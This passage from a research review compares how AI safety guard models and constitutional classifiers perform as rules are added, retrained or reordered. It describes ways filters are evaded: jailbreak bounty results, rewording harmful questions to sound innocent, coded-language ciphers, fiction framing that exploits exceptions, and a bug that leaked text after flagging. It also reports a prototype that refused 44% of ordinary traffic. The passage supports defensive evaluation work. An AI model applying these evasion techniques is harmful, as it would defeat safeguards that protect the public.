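| Cybersecurity | 61.9% | 88.0% | 81.6% | 83.5% |

Llama Guard improved with each version on social media, but its second version did better than either later version in the other four areas. In cybersecurity, the closest of the five areas to severe harm, the detection rate was 86.2% for the second version, 69.8% for the third and 75.9% for the fourth. By contrast, MD-Judge, a guard model from OpenSafetyLab, improved in every area, from below 20% in its first version to above 56% in its second. Its cybersecurity rate rose from 19.8% to 89.1%.

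None of these comparisons can show that added categories caused a loss, because so much else changed between versions. The first Llama Guard has 7 billion weights and the fourth has 12 billion, and they started from different language models. Meta has not released the training data, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, so outsiders can't check whether the share of hate speech examples shrank. Kang and colleagues also compared the models' final classifications without matching false positive rates, so some of the differences may only reflect how readily each version flags content.

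The benchmark also doesn't show whether larger models cope better with many categories. The version of Llama Guard 3 with 1 billion weights had a higher average F1 than the version with 8 billion (0.485 against 0.423), and Kang and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't guarantee better moderation. But the smaller model caught only 44% to 53% of harmful items in every area, with precision close to 50%, which is about what random guessing would produce on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items.

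### Adding a second objective to training

Better evidence of negative transfer comes from developers who change the training objective but keep the data and the starting model the same. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, did this with a guard model that learns from 167 policies in 19 different lists, including rules from the human resources departments of technology companies. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The full version uses this reward:

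reward = format × (a₁ × safety + a₂ × category)

The safety term is 1 if the model correctly labels an item safe or unsafe, and the category term is 1 if it names the right category. The format term rewards concise, correctly formatted answers. The factors a₁ and a₂ add up to 1, so increasing the reward for naming the right category reduces the reward for labeling safety correctly.

Li and colleagues trained some models with a reward for the safety label but not the category, and others with rewards for both. When they started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, adding the category reward lowered average accuracy on the safety label from 85.5% to 82.3%, and accuracy on WildGuard's test from 87.2% to 80.0%. When they started from the newer Qwen3-8B, average accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 84.1%.

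The larger loss probably wasn't a simple trade between the two goals, because Qwen2.5 also got worse at naming categories, from 67.3% to 54.1%, even though it was now rewarded for naming them correctly. The team had also made the format rules stricter, which may have contributed. The apparent conflict disappeared when they trained each model on 1,383 worked examples before using both rewards. Accuracy on the safety label then rose to 85.7% and 86.4%, higher than with the safety reward alone.

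The same study includes a limited check on clearly harmful requests using HEx-PHI, a test set that contains only harmful prompts. Accuracy on it is therefore the detection rate and does not account for false alarms. A Qwen2.5 model trained with a fixed list of policies caught 97.3% of the prompts. One trained by the same method with varying lists caught 94.8%, and the full version, with worked examples and both rewards, caught 97.2%. The three Qwen3 models differed by less than half a percentage point.

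### Overfitting to the training policy

A company might retrain its filter on the new rule alone, perhaps because it no longer has the original data. This amounts to setting the original task's multiplier in the weighted sum to zero, so training does nothing to preserve the filter's ability to catch the original harms. A model can also overfit, learning the particular policy in its training data so closely that it performs badly under any other.

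*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with SafeEditBench, a test of 62 pairs of images. Each pair has an unsafe image and a copy in which only the unsafe detail is changed, such as a weapon turned into a camera. Human annotators labelled the images under five policies, from L1, which permits everything, to L5, which forbids even a kiss. L3 and L4 are close to mainstream standards. The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. The table gives accuracy for L1, under which every image is safe, and F1 for the rest.

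| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 47.5% | 20.6% | 37.4% | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Trained on L1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on L4 | 62.7% | 14.6% | 41.0% | 73.7% | 58.4% |
| Trained on L5 | 40.7% | 19.2% | 41.0% | 73.0% | 84.4% |

Training on L1 produced a model that labels every image safe. This is an extreme case, because L1 permits everything and so gives the model no unsafe examples to learn from. Piao and colleagues also describe severe losses from training on L5, but their figures show drops of about seven percentage points on L1 and one on L2, with small gains on L3 and L4. The L4 result may be more worrying, because L4 is an ordinary policy and training on it lowered F1 on the stricter L5 by 12 points.

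The training method also mattered. Training on L4 by reinforcement learning, rather than by imitating labelled answers, raised F1 on L5 by about three points. The team also examined QwenGuard-7B, an image filter that other researchers had trained by imitation. It scored 84.6% on its own benchmark but averaged 36.0% on four general tests of image understanding, compared with 56.9% for the model without safety training. It answered one multiple-choice question about cars with a safety verdict. A model trained on the same data by reinforcement learning showed no such drop, averaging 57.0% on the general tests.

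Text filters overfit as well. *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) compared several guard models with the general-purpose models they were built from. The comparison used a financial test with 2,333 items, and each prompt included the rules, such as those against disclosing confidential information. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 65%, while the general-purpose Llama 3.1 of the same size scored 81%. Two versions of Google's ShieldGemma and one of IBM's Granite Guardian also did worse than their general-purpose counterparts.

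Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, a 1-billion-weight Llama and a 2-billion-weight Gemma, on the Aegis 2.0 data, which covers general safety categories. On Aegis's own test, Llama's F1 rose from 72% to 87% and Gemma's from 82% to 87%. On the financial test, Gemma's F1 fell from 81% to 75%, but Llama's rose from 54% to 71%, so overfitting didn't harm every measure. Both models almost completely lost the ability to identify which financial rule an item broke, with F1 falling from 19% to 2% for Llama and from 19% to 1% for Gemma.

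The team's remedy, augmented policy training, changes the policy during training so that the model has to read it:

- Category deletion removes between one and five randomly chosen categories from the policy attached to an example. If the example is harmful, at least one category that it violates stays on the list.
- Guideline editing uses another language model to rewrite a policy so that a previously allowed request now violates it. If no existing category can be adapted, the language model may write a new one. Requests that are plainly harmless keep their original label.

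With both changes, Llama's F1 on the financial test rose from 71% to 83%. Its detection rate there rose from 55% to 78%, while its precision fell from 99% to 90%. Its F1 on the original Aegis test stayed at 87%, so the model had learned to apply unfamiliar rules without a measurable loss on the familiar ones. Gemma's results were less consistent. Its F1 on the financial test rose from 75% to 80%, but its detection rate fell from 64% to 57% on Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that models should refuse.

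Liu and colleagues also tested whether the extra training data alone explained the improvement. When they duplicated existing examples to reach the same number of training examples, Llama's financial F1 fell to 67%. Category deletion alone raised it to 77%, while guideline editing alone gave 67% because the model flagged every item. Guideline editing only turns allowed requests into forbidden ones, so the model could learn to guess that a request is forbidden without using the policy. A company could make the same mistake by training its filter on many violations of a new brand rule and too few similar requests that comply with it.

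*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) describes a way to balance the training examples for image filters. Its training data include 1,908 groups that each show the same image with one policy that forbids it and one that allows it. So a filter can't determine the right answer from the image alone, and there are as many examples to block as to pass.

### The nearest test of an unrelated goal

Ghosh and colleagues also ran the experiment in this group that comes closest to adding an unrelated goal to a safety filter. They mixed their safety data with data for topic-following, the task of keeping a chatbot to its assigned subject. The added data consist of 1,080 conversations in nine domains, in which some user messages fit the chatbot's instructions and others are meant to draw it off topic. A message can be off topic without being dangerous, so the new task serves a different purpose from the original.

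The team trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with and without the topic data and tested both versions on content safety. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Test | Safety data only, F1 | With topic data, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, OpenAI's moderation test | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| Harmful requests, WildGuard's test | 82.1% | 81.6% |
| Harmful answers, WildGuard's test | 75.7% | 77.5% |
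| Harmful answers, XSTest | 88.3% | 86.2% |
| Average | 80.8% | 81.6% |

The added goal slightly improved the average but lowered two of the four scores. The larger loss, on XSTest, may be real, since the three runs without topic data had very similar scores on that test. But XSTest has only 446 answers, and the team doesn't report how much the runs with topic data varied. For some of the team's other models, the standard deviation on XSTest was about two points, as large as the loss.

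The topic data also helped the filter enforce rules that weren't in its training policy. F1 rose from 89.5% to 94.1% for medical advice, from 72.2% to 74.8% for financial advice, and from 69.9% to 77.2% for requests to generate sexual images. These gains suggest that the two tasks were mostly compatible because both require the filter to compare a message with written limits. Earlier research had found that models trained on topic-following alone could moderate unsafe content about as well as Llama Guard. Recognising copied song lyrics requires a different skill, so adding a copyright rule might not help in the same way.

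The experiment also doesn't show whether the filter got better at catching the most severe harms. Each test mixes many kinds of unsafe content, so a filter could score higher overall by spotting more insults while missing more requests about weapons. The four-point gain in F1 on OpenAI's test could also come from fewer false alarms rather than more detections. Researchers could check by comparing how many weapons requests the two versions catch at the same false positive rate.

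## Giving one guard model many policies to read

Adding a goal to a guard model's prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it avoids the conflicts that retraining can cause. But the model then reads the new rule every time it judges a weapons request, and the longer policy may make it worse at applying the weapons rule. In the best available comparison, guard models lost little accuracy when they read about 16 independent rules together instead of one at a time. They did far worse when rules changed each other's meaning through exceptions and conditions.

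### How a guard model applies a written policy

*GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a third-party guide to OpenAI's guard models of the same name, recommends a policy that defines key terms, lists what to flag and what to allow, and gives four to six short labelled examples. The operator puts the content to check after the policy, and the model answers 1 for a violation or 0 for none.

A guard model that checks many rules can give one answer for the whole policy or list the rules that the content breaks. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model for AI agents to write a short explanation, followed by the label of every broken rule or a marker that none were broken. A list is more useful to a company with unrelated goals. If the model only answers "violation", the company can't tell a request for a weapon from a request for a competitor's prices, so it can't block the first and only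 log the second.

A guard model has more ways to make mistakes when it has more rules to apply. It might overlook a rule in the middle of a long list, apply one rule's exception to another, or stop checking after it finds one violation.

The guide says that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, based on early testing, and that the models still give reasonable results at around 10,000. A token is a word or part of a word, and 600 tokens is roughly 450 English words. A careful policy on one kind of harm, with definitions and examples, could use all 600. If a company added five more goals in the same detail, its policy would be far longer than recommended but still well below 10,000 tokens. The guide advises customers to experiment, since the best length varies.

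### Why scores for many policies look so low

In its *Technical Report* (2025), OpenAI gave each of its guard models several policies at once and had it classify each text under every policy. OpenAI measured exact-match accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if every classification is right. The table also shows each model's F1 on two public tests of ordinary moderation.

| Model | Right on every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation test | F1, ToxicChat |
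|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal to OpenAI) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

It would be easy to conclude that reading several policies cuts a guard model's performance from about 80% to below 50%. But the tests use different texts and different measures, and exact-match accuracy falls as policies are added even if the model judges each one as well as before. If a model is right on each of n rules with probability p, and its errors are independent, then

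exact-match accuracy = pⁿ

Suppose a guard is right 95% of the time on its weapons rule, and the company adds 15 unrelated rules, with the guard also right 95% of the time on each. Exact-match accuracy falls from 95% to 0.95¹⁶, or 44%, even though the guard is still right 95% of the time about weapons.

Errors often cluster on the same difficult texts, which raises exact-match accuracy. It would be 95% if all the errors fell on the same 5% of texts, but only 20% if no two errors fell on the same text.

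OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so outsiders can't calculate the accuracy on each policy from the 46.3% figure. If errors were independent, per-policy accuracy would be about 86% with five policies and 96% with 20. Exact-match accuracy also magnifies differences between models. With ten policies, Safety Reasoner's six-point lead over gpt-oss-safeguard-120b would mean a difference of about one point per policy.

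The scores show that training a model to read policies helps. The safeguard models are retrained versions of gpt-oss, and the larger one scored 14 points higher than the model it was trained from. But exact-match accuracy counts a missed bioweapons request the same as a false alarm about a brand rule, so it can't show whether added rules have weakened the filter's core safety performance.

### Sixteen rules at once or one at a time

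*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, provides the most detailed comparison of reading a whole policy with reading one rule at a time. Its test contains 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots in ten areas, including privacy, fraud and critical infrastructure. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the model has to list every rule the conversation breaks.

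- The simplest policies have 16 rules on average, and the model can judge each one independently. About half of the rules are distractors, which concern the same topic but don't apply to anything in the conversation. In one example, a startup founder asks how to store customers' voice recordings without asking for consent each time. One distractor forbids instructions for collecting voice recordings from public websites, which the founder never requests.
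- The middle level adds exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditions, which can turn acceptable behaviour into a violation. These policies average 29 rules.
- The hardest level restates policies of this kind in invented terminology, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety. These average 33 rules.

The main score is a matching rate that gives partial credit. If a conversation breaks six rules, a model gets full credit for listing exactly those six, half credit if it misses one, wrongly adds one, or does both, and no credit for a worse answer.

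Zhang and colleagues first gave each model the whole policy. They then gave GPT-5.5 and several guard models one target rule at a time, with any other parts of the policy needed to judge it, and combined the answers into a list.

| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented terms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 70.7% | 56.8% | 32.9% | 54.2% |
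| GPT-5.5, rule by rule | 64.5% | 69.9% | 32.1% | 55.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 56.8% | 12.1% | 2.1% | 23.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, rule by rule | 65.3% | 64.7% | 27.2% | 52.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, whole policy | 55.7% | 8.8% | 0.9% | 22.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, rule by rule | 58.3% | 53.4% | 21.9% | 44.5% |

The average for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b more than doubled when it judged one rule at a time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that guard models have trouble combining rules into a whole policy, as well as understanding individual rules. A company might take this to mean that every added rule does serious damage.

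The results by level don't support that reading. Only about a tenth of the improvement came from the simplest policies, where the matching rate rose by 8.5 points. The smaller safeguard model gained less than three points there, and GPT-5.5 lost six. GPT-5.5 may have done worse because neighbouring rules help a model tell where each rule stops. Its two figures also cover slightly different conversations, because Zhang and colleagues excluded cases that a model refused to judge. Those cases were 7.9% of the total with whole policies and 2.1% rule by rule.

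The much larger gains at the harder levels have two possible causes besides the number of rules. First, the rules start to depend on each other between the simplest level and the middle one, as their number rises from 16 to 29. Second, when a model judged one rule at a time, the researchers had already picked out the exceptions and conditions that affected it, while a model reading the whole policy had to find them itself. To separate these causes, a researcher could add 13 independent rules to the simplest policies, or keep the middle-level policies whole but print each exception beside the rule it modifies.

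Exact-match accuracy on the simplest policies gives a rough estimate of how reading 16 rules together affects accuracy on each rule. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 38.6% with the whole policy and 46.5% rule by rule. If errors were independent, it judged about 94.3% of individual rules correctly with the whole policy and 95.4% one at a time, so reading the rules together added about one error per hundred judgements. The smaller safeguard model's per-rule accuracy was about 94% both ways, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better with the whole policy.

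An extra error per hundred judgements could still matter when the harm is severe. If all the extra errors were missed violations, the detection rate would fall by more than one percentage point, because only about a third of the rules in these policies were broken.

Zhang and colleagues also traced each error to the type of rule involved. On the simplest policies, distractors caused few of the errors, and for many models the other rules caused more than 90%. In a typical error, the model reacted to a keyword without checking who had used it or whether the speaker was rejecting the idea. This is mildly reassuring for a company with unrelated goals. A rule about competitors' products is even less related to a weapons request than these distractors are to their conversations, so it probably wouldn't trigger many false alarms on such requests. But the analysis doesn't show whether the distractors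 made models worse at judging the rules that did apply.

At the middle level, exceptions caused the most errors for most models. Models often reacted to a phrase that seemed to trigger an exception, missed other details that ruled it out, and marked a real violation as allowed. An added goal that comes with permissions could cause the same problem. For example, a publisher might add a rule that allows violent content in fiction, and the guard might then allow a request for bomb instructions presented as a short story.

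The test has limits. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and other language models checked them and decided by majority vote which rules each conversation broke. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the decisions they sampled, and the team removed disputed cases. But if even 1% of labels were wrong at random, a perfect guard model's exact-match accuracy would be only 85% on a 16-rule policy and 72% on a 33-rule one. Zhang and colleagues didn't test people on the same task, so it is unclear how well a trained moderator would do.

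Conversations in this test also break five to seven rules on average. A filter that blocks any conversation that breaks a rule needs to find only one broken rule, so it could block nearly every bad conversation and still have a very low exact-match score.

### Whether guards follow the rules they read

A guard model might flag a request because it breaks a rule in the policy, or because it resembles unsafe requests in the model's training data. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this in *LPG* by changing the policy but not the content. They used Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3-4B, with and without written reasoning, and DynaGuard-8B, the largest guard model introduced in *DynaGuard*, trained to enforce rules written by customers.

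When the Johns Hopkins team removed the whole policy, all three models labeled almost everything safe and F1 fell below 6%, so the models did depend on having a policy. The team then took examples that broke a rule and removed only that rule. This made "safe" the correct answer, because the content broke none of the remaining rules. Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases without written reasoning and 82% with it, while DynaGuard-8B switched in only 36%.

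One explanation for DynaGuard's result is that a list of rules biases it toward finding a violation, so it looks for suspicious content without checking which rule applies. Another is that some examples also broke one of the remaining rules but were mislabeled, although such errors would affect all three models.

Li and colleagues also reordered the rules without rewording them. They used a version of GuardSet-X, the benchmark by Kang and colleagues, that combines its policies into longer lists.

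| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed order | Same verdict in different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

Reordering the rules changed DynaGuard's accuracy by more than seven points, though order shouldn't affect the verdict. It improved the accuracy of GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning, by six points. Adding a rule at the top of a policy moves every rule below it, so a company's detection rate could change because of the new order rather than the new rule's content. A fair test would try several orders with and without the new rule.

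Li and colleagues conclude that training DynaGuard on custom policies weakened its ability to reason about them. This is hard to confirm because they compared it with Qwen3-4B, a different and smaller model, rather than with the model DynaGuard was trained from. They also developed a competing guard model. But Zhang and colleagues independently found a similar weakness. On their simplest policies, judged one rule at a time, DynaGuard-8B had a matching rate of 17.1%, compared with 58.3% for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model.

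A guard that relies on its training rather than the written rules could be better at catching severe harms. It might flag a request for nerve gas even if it misses the relevant rule in a long policy. But it is harder to correct, because removing or narrowing a rule won't reliably stop its false alarms.

### DynaGuard and policies of different lengths

DynaGuard's developers, at the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One, also created DynaBench, a set of chatbot conversations paired with custom policies. Many of the rules concern business rather than safety, such as a ban on offering discounts or an instruction to call the company a "leader in innovation". The 543 test policies have between one and 91 rules each, with a median of ten.

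GPT-4o labeled the training conversations one rule at a time, because general-purpose models do best that way. The guard model then had to read the whole policy and decide whether the conversation broke any rule. Human reviewers agreed with the labels on 92.6% of a sample of 743 difficult training examples.

Alibaba's Qwen3, the model DynaGuard is built on, became less accurate on this test as policies grew from a single rule to more than 40. Part of the decline may come from harder conversations, because some test conversations deliberately combine a long policy with a long dialogue and a violation that the model can identify only by connecting several messages.

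Feng and colleagues found that a guard model trained on policies of up to 100 rules lost little or no accuracy on the longest policies. They tested it on 1,000 records, mostly of AI agents at work. The 8-billion-parameter version correctly judged whether a record broke the policy in 89.5% of all cases and 88.4% of those with 51 to 100 rules. It identified every broken rule in 77.1% of all cases and 77.2% of those with the longest policies.

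This result shows that a guard can handle a long policy, at least when the test resembles its training data. It doesn't rule out that longer policies reduce accuracy, because the records with long policies also differ from those with short ones in content and in the share of violations. The same model was 76.8% accurate on DynaBench, which it hadn't trained on, compared with 80.1% for DynaGuard-8B.

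Accuracy also doesn't show whether a guard's errors are missed violations or false alarms. On Feng and colleagues' test, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.2 caught 93.8% of violations but, judging by its precision, also flagged about 42% of compliant records. The specialised guard caught 82.2% of violations and wrongly flagged about 3% of compliant records. On DynaBench, GPT-5.2's false-alarm rate was only about 9%. A company using GPT-5.2 as its guard might therefore still catch most violations under a demanding policy but far exceed its limit on false alarms.

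The result in *DynaGuard* most relevant to unrelated goals comes from varying the training data rather than the policy length. *DynaGuard* trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model on safety data, on DynaBench, or on an equal mix of the two. The table shows F1 scores on WildGuard's safety test and on DynaBench.

| Training examples | WildGuard's test, F1 | DynaBench, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 safety | 79.6% | 33.3% |
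| 40,000 DynaBench | 68.0% | 75.4% |
| 20,000 of each | 77.2% | 66.7% |
| 40,000 of each | 74.5% | 71.8% |

Adding 40,000 DynaBench examples to the 40,000 safety examples lowered F1 on the safety test by five points, a larger loss than the topic-following data caused on the same kind of test in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Every model also went through a shorter round of reinforcement learning on 11,000 examples, and half of those came from DynaBench for the mixed models, so they got less safety training at that stage. Oddly, the model with more safety examples did worse than the one with 20,000, which suggests that some of the difference is chance. F1 also doesn't show whether the loss came from missed harms, false alarms or both.

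The gain on custom rules was much larger than the loss on safety. A company might accept that tradeoff for ordinary content moderation, but it would be harder to justify for a weapons filter.

### How models cope with many instructions

Researchers have studied instruction load more thoroughly in models that write text than in models that classify it. Kutomanov (2026) reviews this work in *Instruction Capacity*, including IFScale, a 2025 test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues. In IFScale, a model must write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 specified words, and each word counts as a separate instruction. With 500 instructions, the best of the 20 models tested followed 68% of them.

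Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 followed nearly every instruction until the list reached a certain length, then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 lost accuracy steadily as the list grew, while GPT-4o lost most of it early. When there were many instructions, most errors were omissions. At 150 to 200 instructions, models broke those near the end of the list noticeably more often than those near the beginning.

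Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini Flash, between 10 and 160 rules about word counts, required words and similar features. By 80 rules, no model produced an answer that followed every rule, whether the rules appeared as a list, a table or prose. This is another effect of exact-match scoring. A model that followed each of 80 independent rules 95% of the time would produce a perfect answer about once in 60 attempts, and Eliav made only 20 attempts under each condition.

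*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) tested Llama-3.3-70B on 538 questions, each paired with two to ten instructions. As the number of instructions rose from two to ten, the share that the model followed fell from 88% to 66%. The test excluded instructions that directly contradicted each other, but some of the decline may still come from instructions that are hard to follow together, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating any.

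To measure conflict, the team had the model answer each question with only two of its instructions at a time and counted how often it broke at least one. They used these counts to calculate a conflict score for the full set of instructions. The average score rose from 0.24 for two instructions to 2.03 for ten. Answers with higher scores tended to follow fewer instructions, though the correlation weakened from −0.79 for two instructions to −0.37 for ten.

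These scores are weak evidence of conflict between instructions. The formula adds up the failures for all pairs of instructions and divides by the number of instructions, so the score rises as instructions are added, even if the average pair is no harder. Correcting for this gives about 0.23 per pair, regardless of the number of instructions. A model that follows each instruction 88% of the time would, by chance, break at least one of two in about 23% of answers even if they didn't conflict. The score therefore seems to measure mostly the difficulty of the individual instructions.

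Conflict of this kind also affects a guard model less than a model that generates text. The generating model has to satisfy every instruction in one text, but a guard can find that a message breaks one rule and complies with another. For example, a ban on discussing competitors doesn't make a weapons rule harder to satisfy. For a guard, the closest equivalent is an exception that changes the meaning of another rule, as in the middle level of SafePyramid.

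### The cost of doubling the number of rules

Kutomanov tried to isolate the effect of the number of rules by using a meaningless task whose rules don't conflict. The model receives a string of unrelated words and a list of rules, each replacing one word with another. A program checks every replacement. The study covers 642,430 replacements by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with one to 256 rules.

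The results are in logits, a scale that turns a probability p into the logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Kutomanov found that each doubling of the number of rules, from one to 128, lowered the logit of a correct replacement by about 0.43, with a margin of error of 0.10. The estimate holds other factors constant, including the length of the text and the rule's place in the list. For a list of m rules,

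logit(pₘ) = logit(p₁) − 0.43 × log₂(m)

Suppose a model follows a single rule 95% of the time, and a company adds 15 more:

1. The odds of following one rule are 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1, and the logit is ln(19) = 2.94.
2. Going from one rule to 16 takes four doublings, which cost 4 × 0.43 = 1.72 logits.
3. The new logit is 1.22, which corresponds to a probability of 77%.

With the margin of error, the answer lies between about 70% and 84%. A model that started at 99% with a single rule, rather than 95%, would still follow that rule 95% of the time with 16 rules. The odds of success fall by a factor of about 5.6 from either starting point. The 95% starting rate is only an illustration, because GPT-4o mini did much better than that with one rule. Under the easiest conditions, it could handle 37 or 38 rules before its success rate fell to 95%.

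If a law like this applied to guard models, the first few added rules would cause most of the drop in performance. Adding a second rule would lower a 95% success rate to 92.5%, but adding a sixteenth would lower the same rate only to 94.8%. A company with a long policy would then lose little by adding one more brand rule, while a company with a short weapons policy would have more reason to keep it separate.

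SafePyramid's simplest policies give a rough test of whether the law also holds for classification. When gpt-oss-safeguard-120b judged one rule at a time, it was right about 95.4% of the time, again assuming independent errors. Under Kutomanov's estimate, its accuracy would fall to about 79% with 16 rules, and it would get every rule right in only 2% of conversations. It actually got every rule right in 38.6%. That is a loss of roughly 0.05 logits per doubling, about an eighth of Kutomanov's figure, and GPT-5.5 had no loss. The drop from 95% to 77% is therefore probably far too pessimistic for a modern guard model reading independent rules.

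The gap could arise because Kutomanov's model had to keep applying its rules throughout a text of up to 10,240 words, whereas a guard model reads one exchange and judges each rule once. In Kutomanov's experiment, the share of words that needed replacing also mattered much more than the number of rules. Performance was about nine logits lower when every word needed replacing than when few did, but it fell by less than three logits when the number of rules rose from one to about 100. With unrelated goals, most of a guard model's rules won't apply to any given message.

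Checking many rules can be hard, however. Kutomanov's review describes a 2025 study by Harada and colleagues in which models wrote answers under ten instructions at once. A language model judge, doing much the same job as a guard model, rated 65.7% of the answers as following all ten, but a program that checked them found only 21.3% did. The judge had missed violations in many answers. In the IBM study by Elder and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B was right only 73% of the time when it checked whether answers followed their instructions. Many of those instructions involved counting words or sentences, which language models do poorly. A company whose added rules include length limits or required phrases could check those with ordinary code and leave them out of the guard model's policy.

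## Constitutional classifiers and the choice of a narrow scope

A company can give a filter one narrow job instead of many rules. Anthropic did this with its constitutional classifiers, which it trains on examples generated from a written constitution. The company's two papers on the method test it only on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The latest version refuses about one request in 2,000 and has held up well against paid attackers. Neither paper compares the classifiers with a broader filter, so it is unclear how much of this success comes from the narrow scope.

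### From written rules to a working filter

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. The team wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field and so could guide a non-expert through a long process. Building a filter takes five steps:

1. **Write the constitution.** The chemical weapons version has a harmful list that covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and evading the controls on buying them. A much longer harmless list includes explaining school chemistry and listing common medications.
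2. **Generate examples.** A language model trained to help with any request writes questions for the entries on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. **Vary them.** Software translates and rephrases the examples, wraps them in known jailbreak techniques, and combines these changes. The meaning stays the same, so each example keeps its label.
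4. **Train the classifiers.** One checks requests and the other checks answers. The answer classifier updates its score with every token, so it can stop an answer partway through. Both also train on a pool of ordinary harmless text.
5. **Set the thresholds.** The team tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, the guarded system could refuse at most 0.5 percentage points more than the model alone. The limits were 5% on single-turn WildChat requests and five extra points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

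A wider scope could weaken the filter at the last step. Each classifier gives a single score for the whole constitution, so false alarms from a new category would count against the same limits and could force a higher threshold for weapons.

Even the chemical weapons filter has one rule that isn't about chemicals. The filter flags any attempt to teach the model a cipher or another coded language, whatever the hidden message, because a classifier can't detect harmful content in text it can't decode. This rule presumably blocks some harmless puzzles, but Sharma and colleagues don't report how many.

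### What the harmless list does

The harmless list has three parts. The first is ordinary chemistry, such as how soap works. The second is everyday requests unrelated to chemistry, some of which share words with the harmful list, such as "scaling up production of agriculture". The third is harmful requests that don't involve chemical weapons, such as building a gun, counterfeiting money or hacking into hospitals. The classifier learns to let these through, so other safeguards, including the main model's training to refuse, have to stop them.

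Sharma and colleagues tested whether the list matters by training classifiers without the examples generated from it, keeping only the pool of ordinary harmless text. Including the list improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%. The list probably helps because a classifier that has seen few harmless requests resembling harmful ones gives high scores to many harmless requests, which forces a higher threshold for blocking.

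Removing any one of the three parts also made the classifiers worse, especially the classifier that checks answers. This matters for a company that wants to add hacking to a chemical weapons filter, because it would have to move hacking from the harmless list to the harmful one. The classifier would then lose examples that trained it to detect chemical weapons in particular rather than bad intentions in general. Scoring weapons and hacking separately might preserve that distinction, but nobody appears to have tested this.

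### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype with a CBRN constitution. It was built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and guarded the same model. They ran the test with HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. They invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for finding one strategy that got the model to answer all ten CBRN questions.

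The team scored each answer against a checklist drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted as a success if its score was at least half the unguarded model's average. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and submitted 113 reports that the team accepted for review. No report succeeded on all ten questions. When the team required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the best report succeeded on five questions, and the best participant succeeded on six across all their reports.

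Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary for general readers, says that participants in a bug bounty program found one universal jailbreak. It doesn't explain why this differs from the paper's account. The paper describes one report that seemed to succeed on every question, but only because a software error let text keep appearing after the classifier had flagged it.

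The prototype's robustness is hard to interpret because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter that blocks that much will stop many attacks even if it is bad at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. That refusal rate is also too high for a commercial product. The most successful participants mainly reworded questions to sound innocent or drew out very long answers that happened to match items on the checklist. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

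### The version with 0.38 points of extra refusals

For the next version, Sharma and colleagues narrowed the constitution to chemical weapons, expanded the harmless list, added training data and reset the thresholds. They built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. They tested this version with automated jailbreaks built around ten chemical weapons questions instead of recruiting attackers again. The main test used 5,681 attempts with techniques that weren't in the classifiers' training data.

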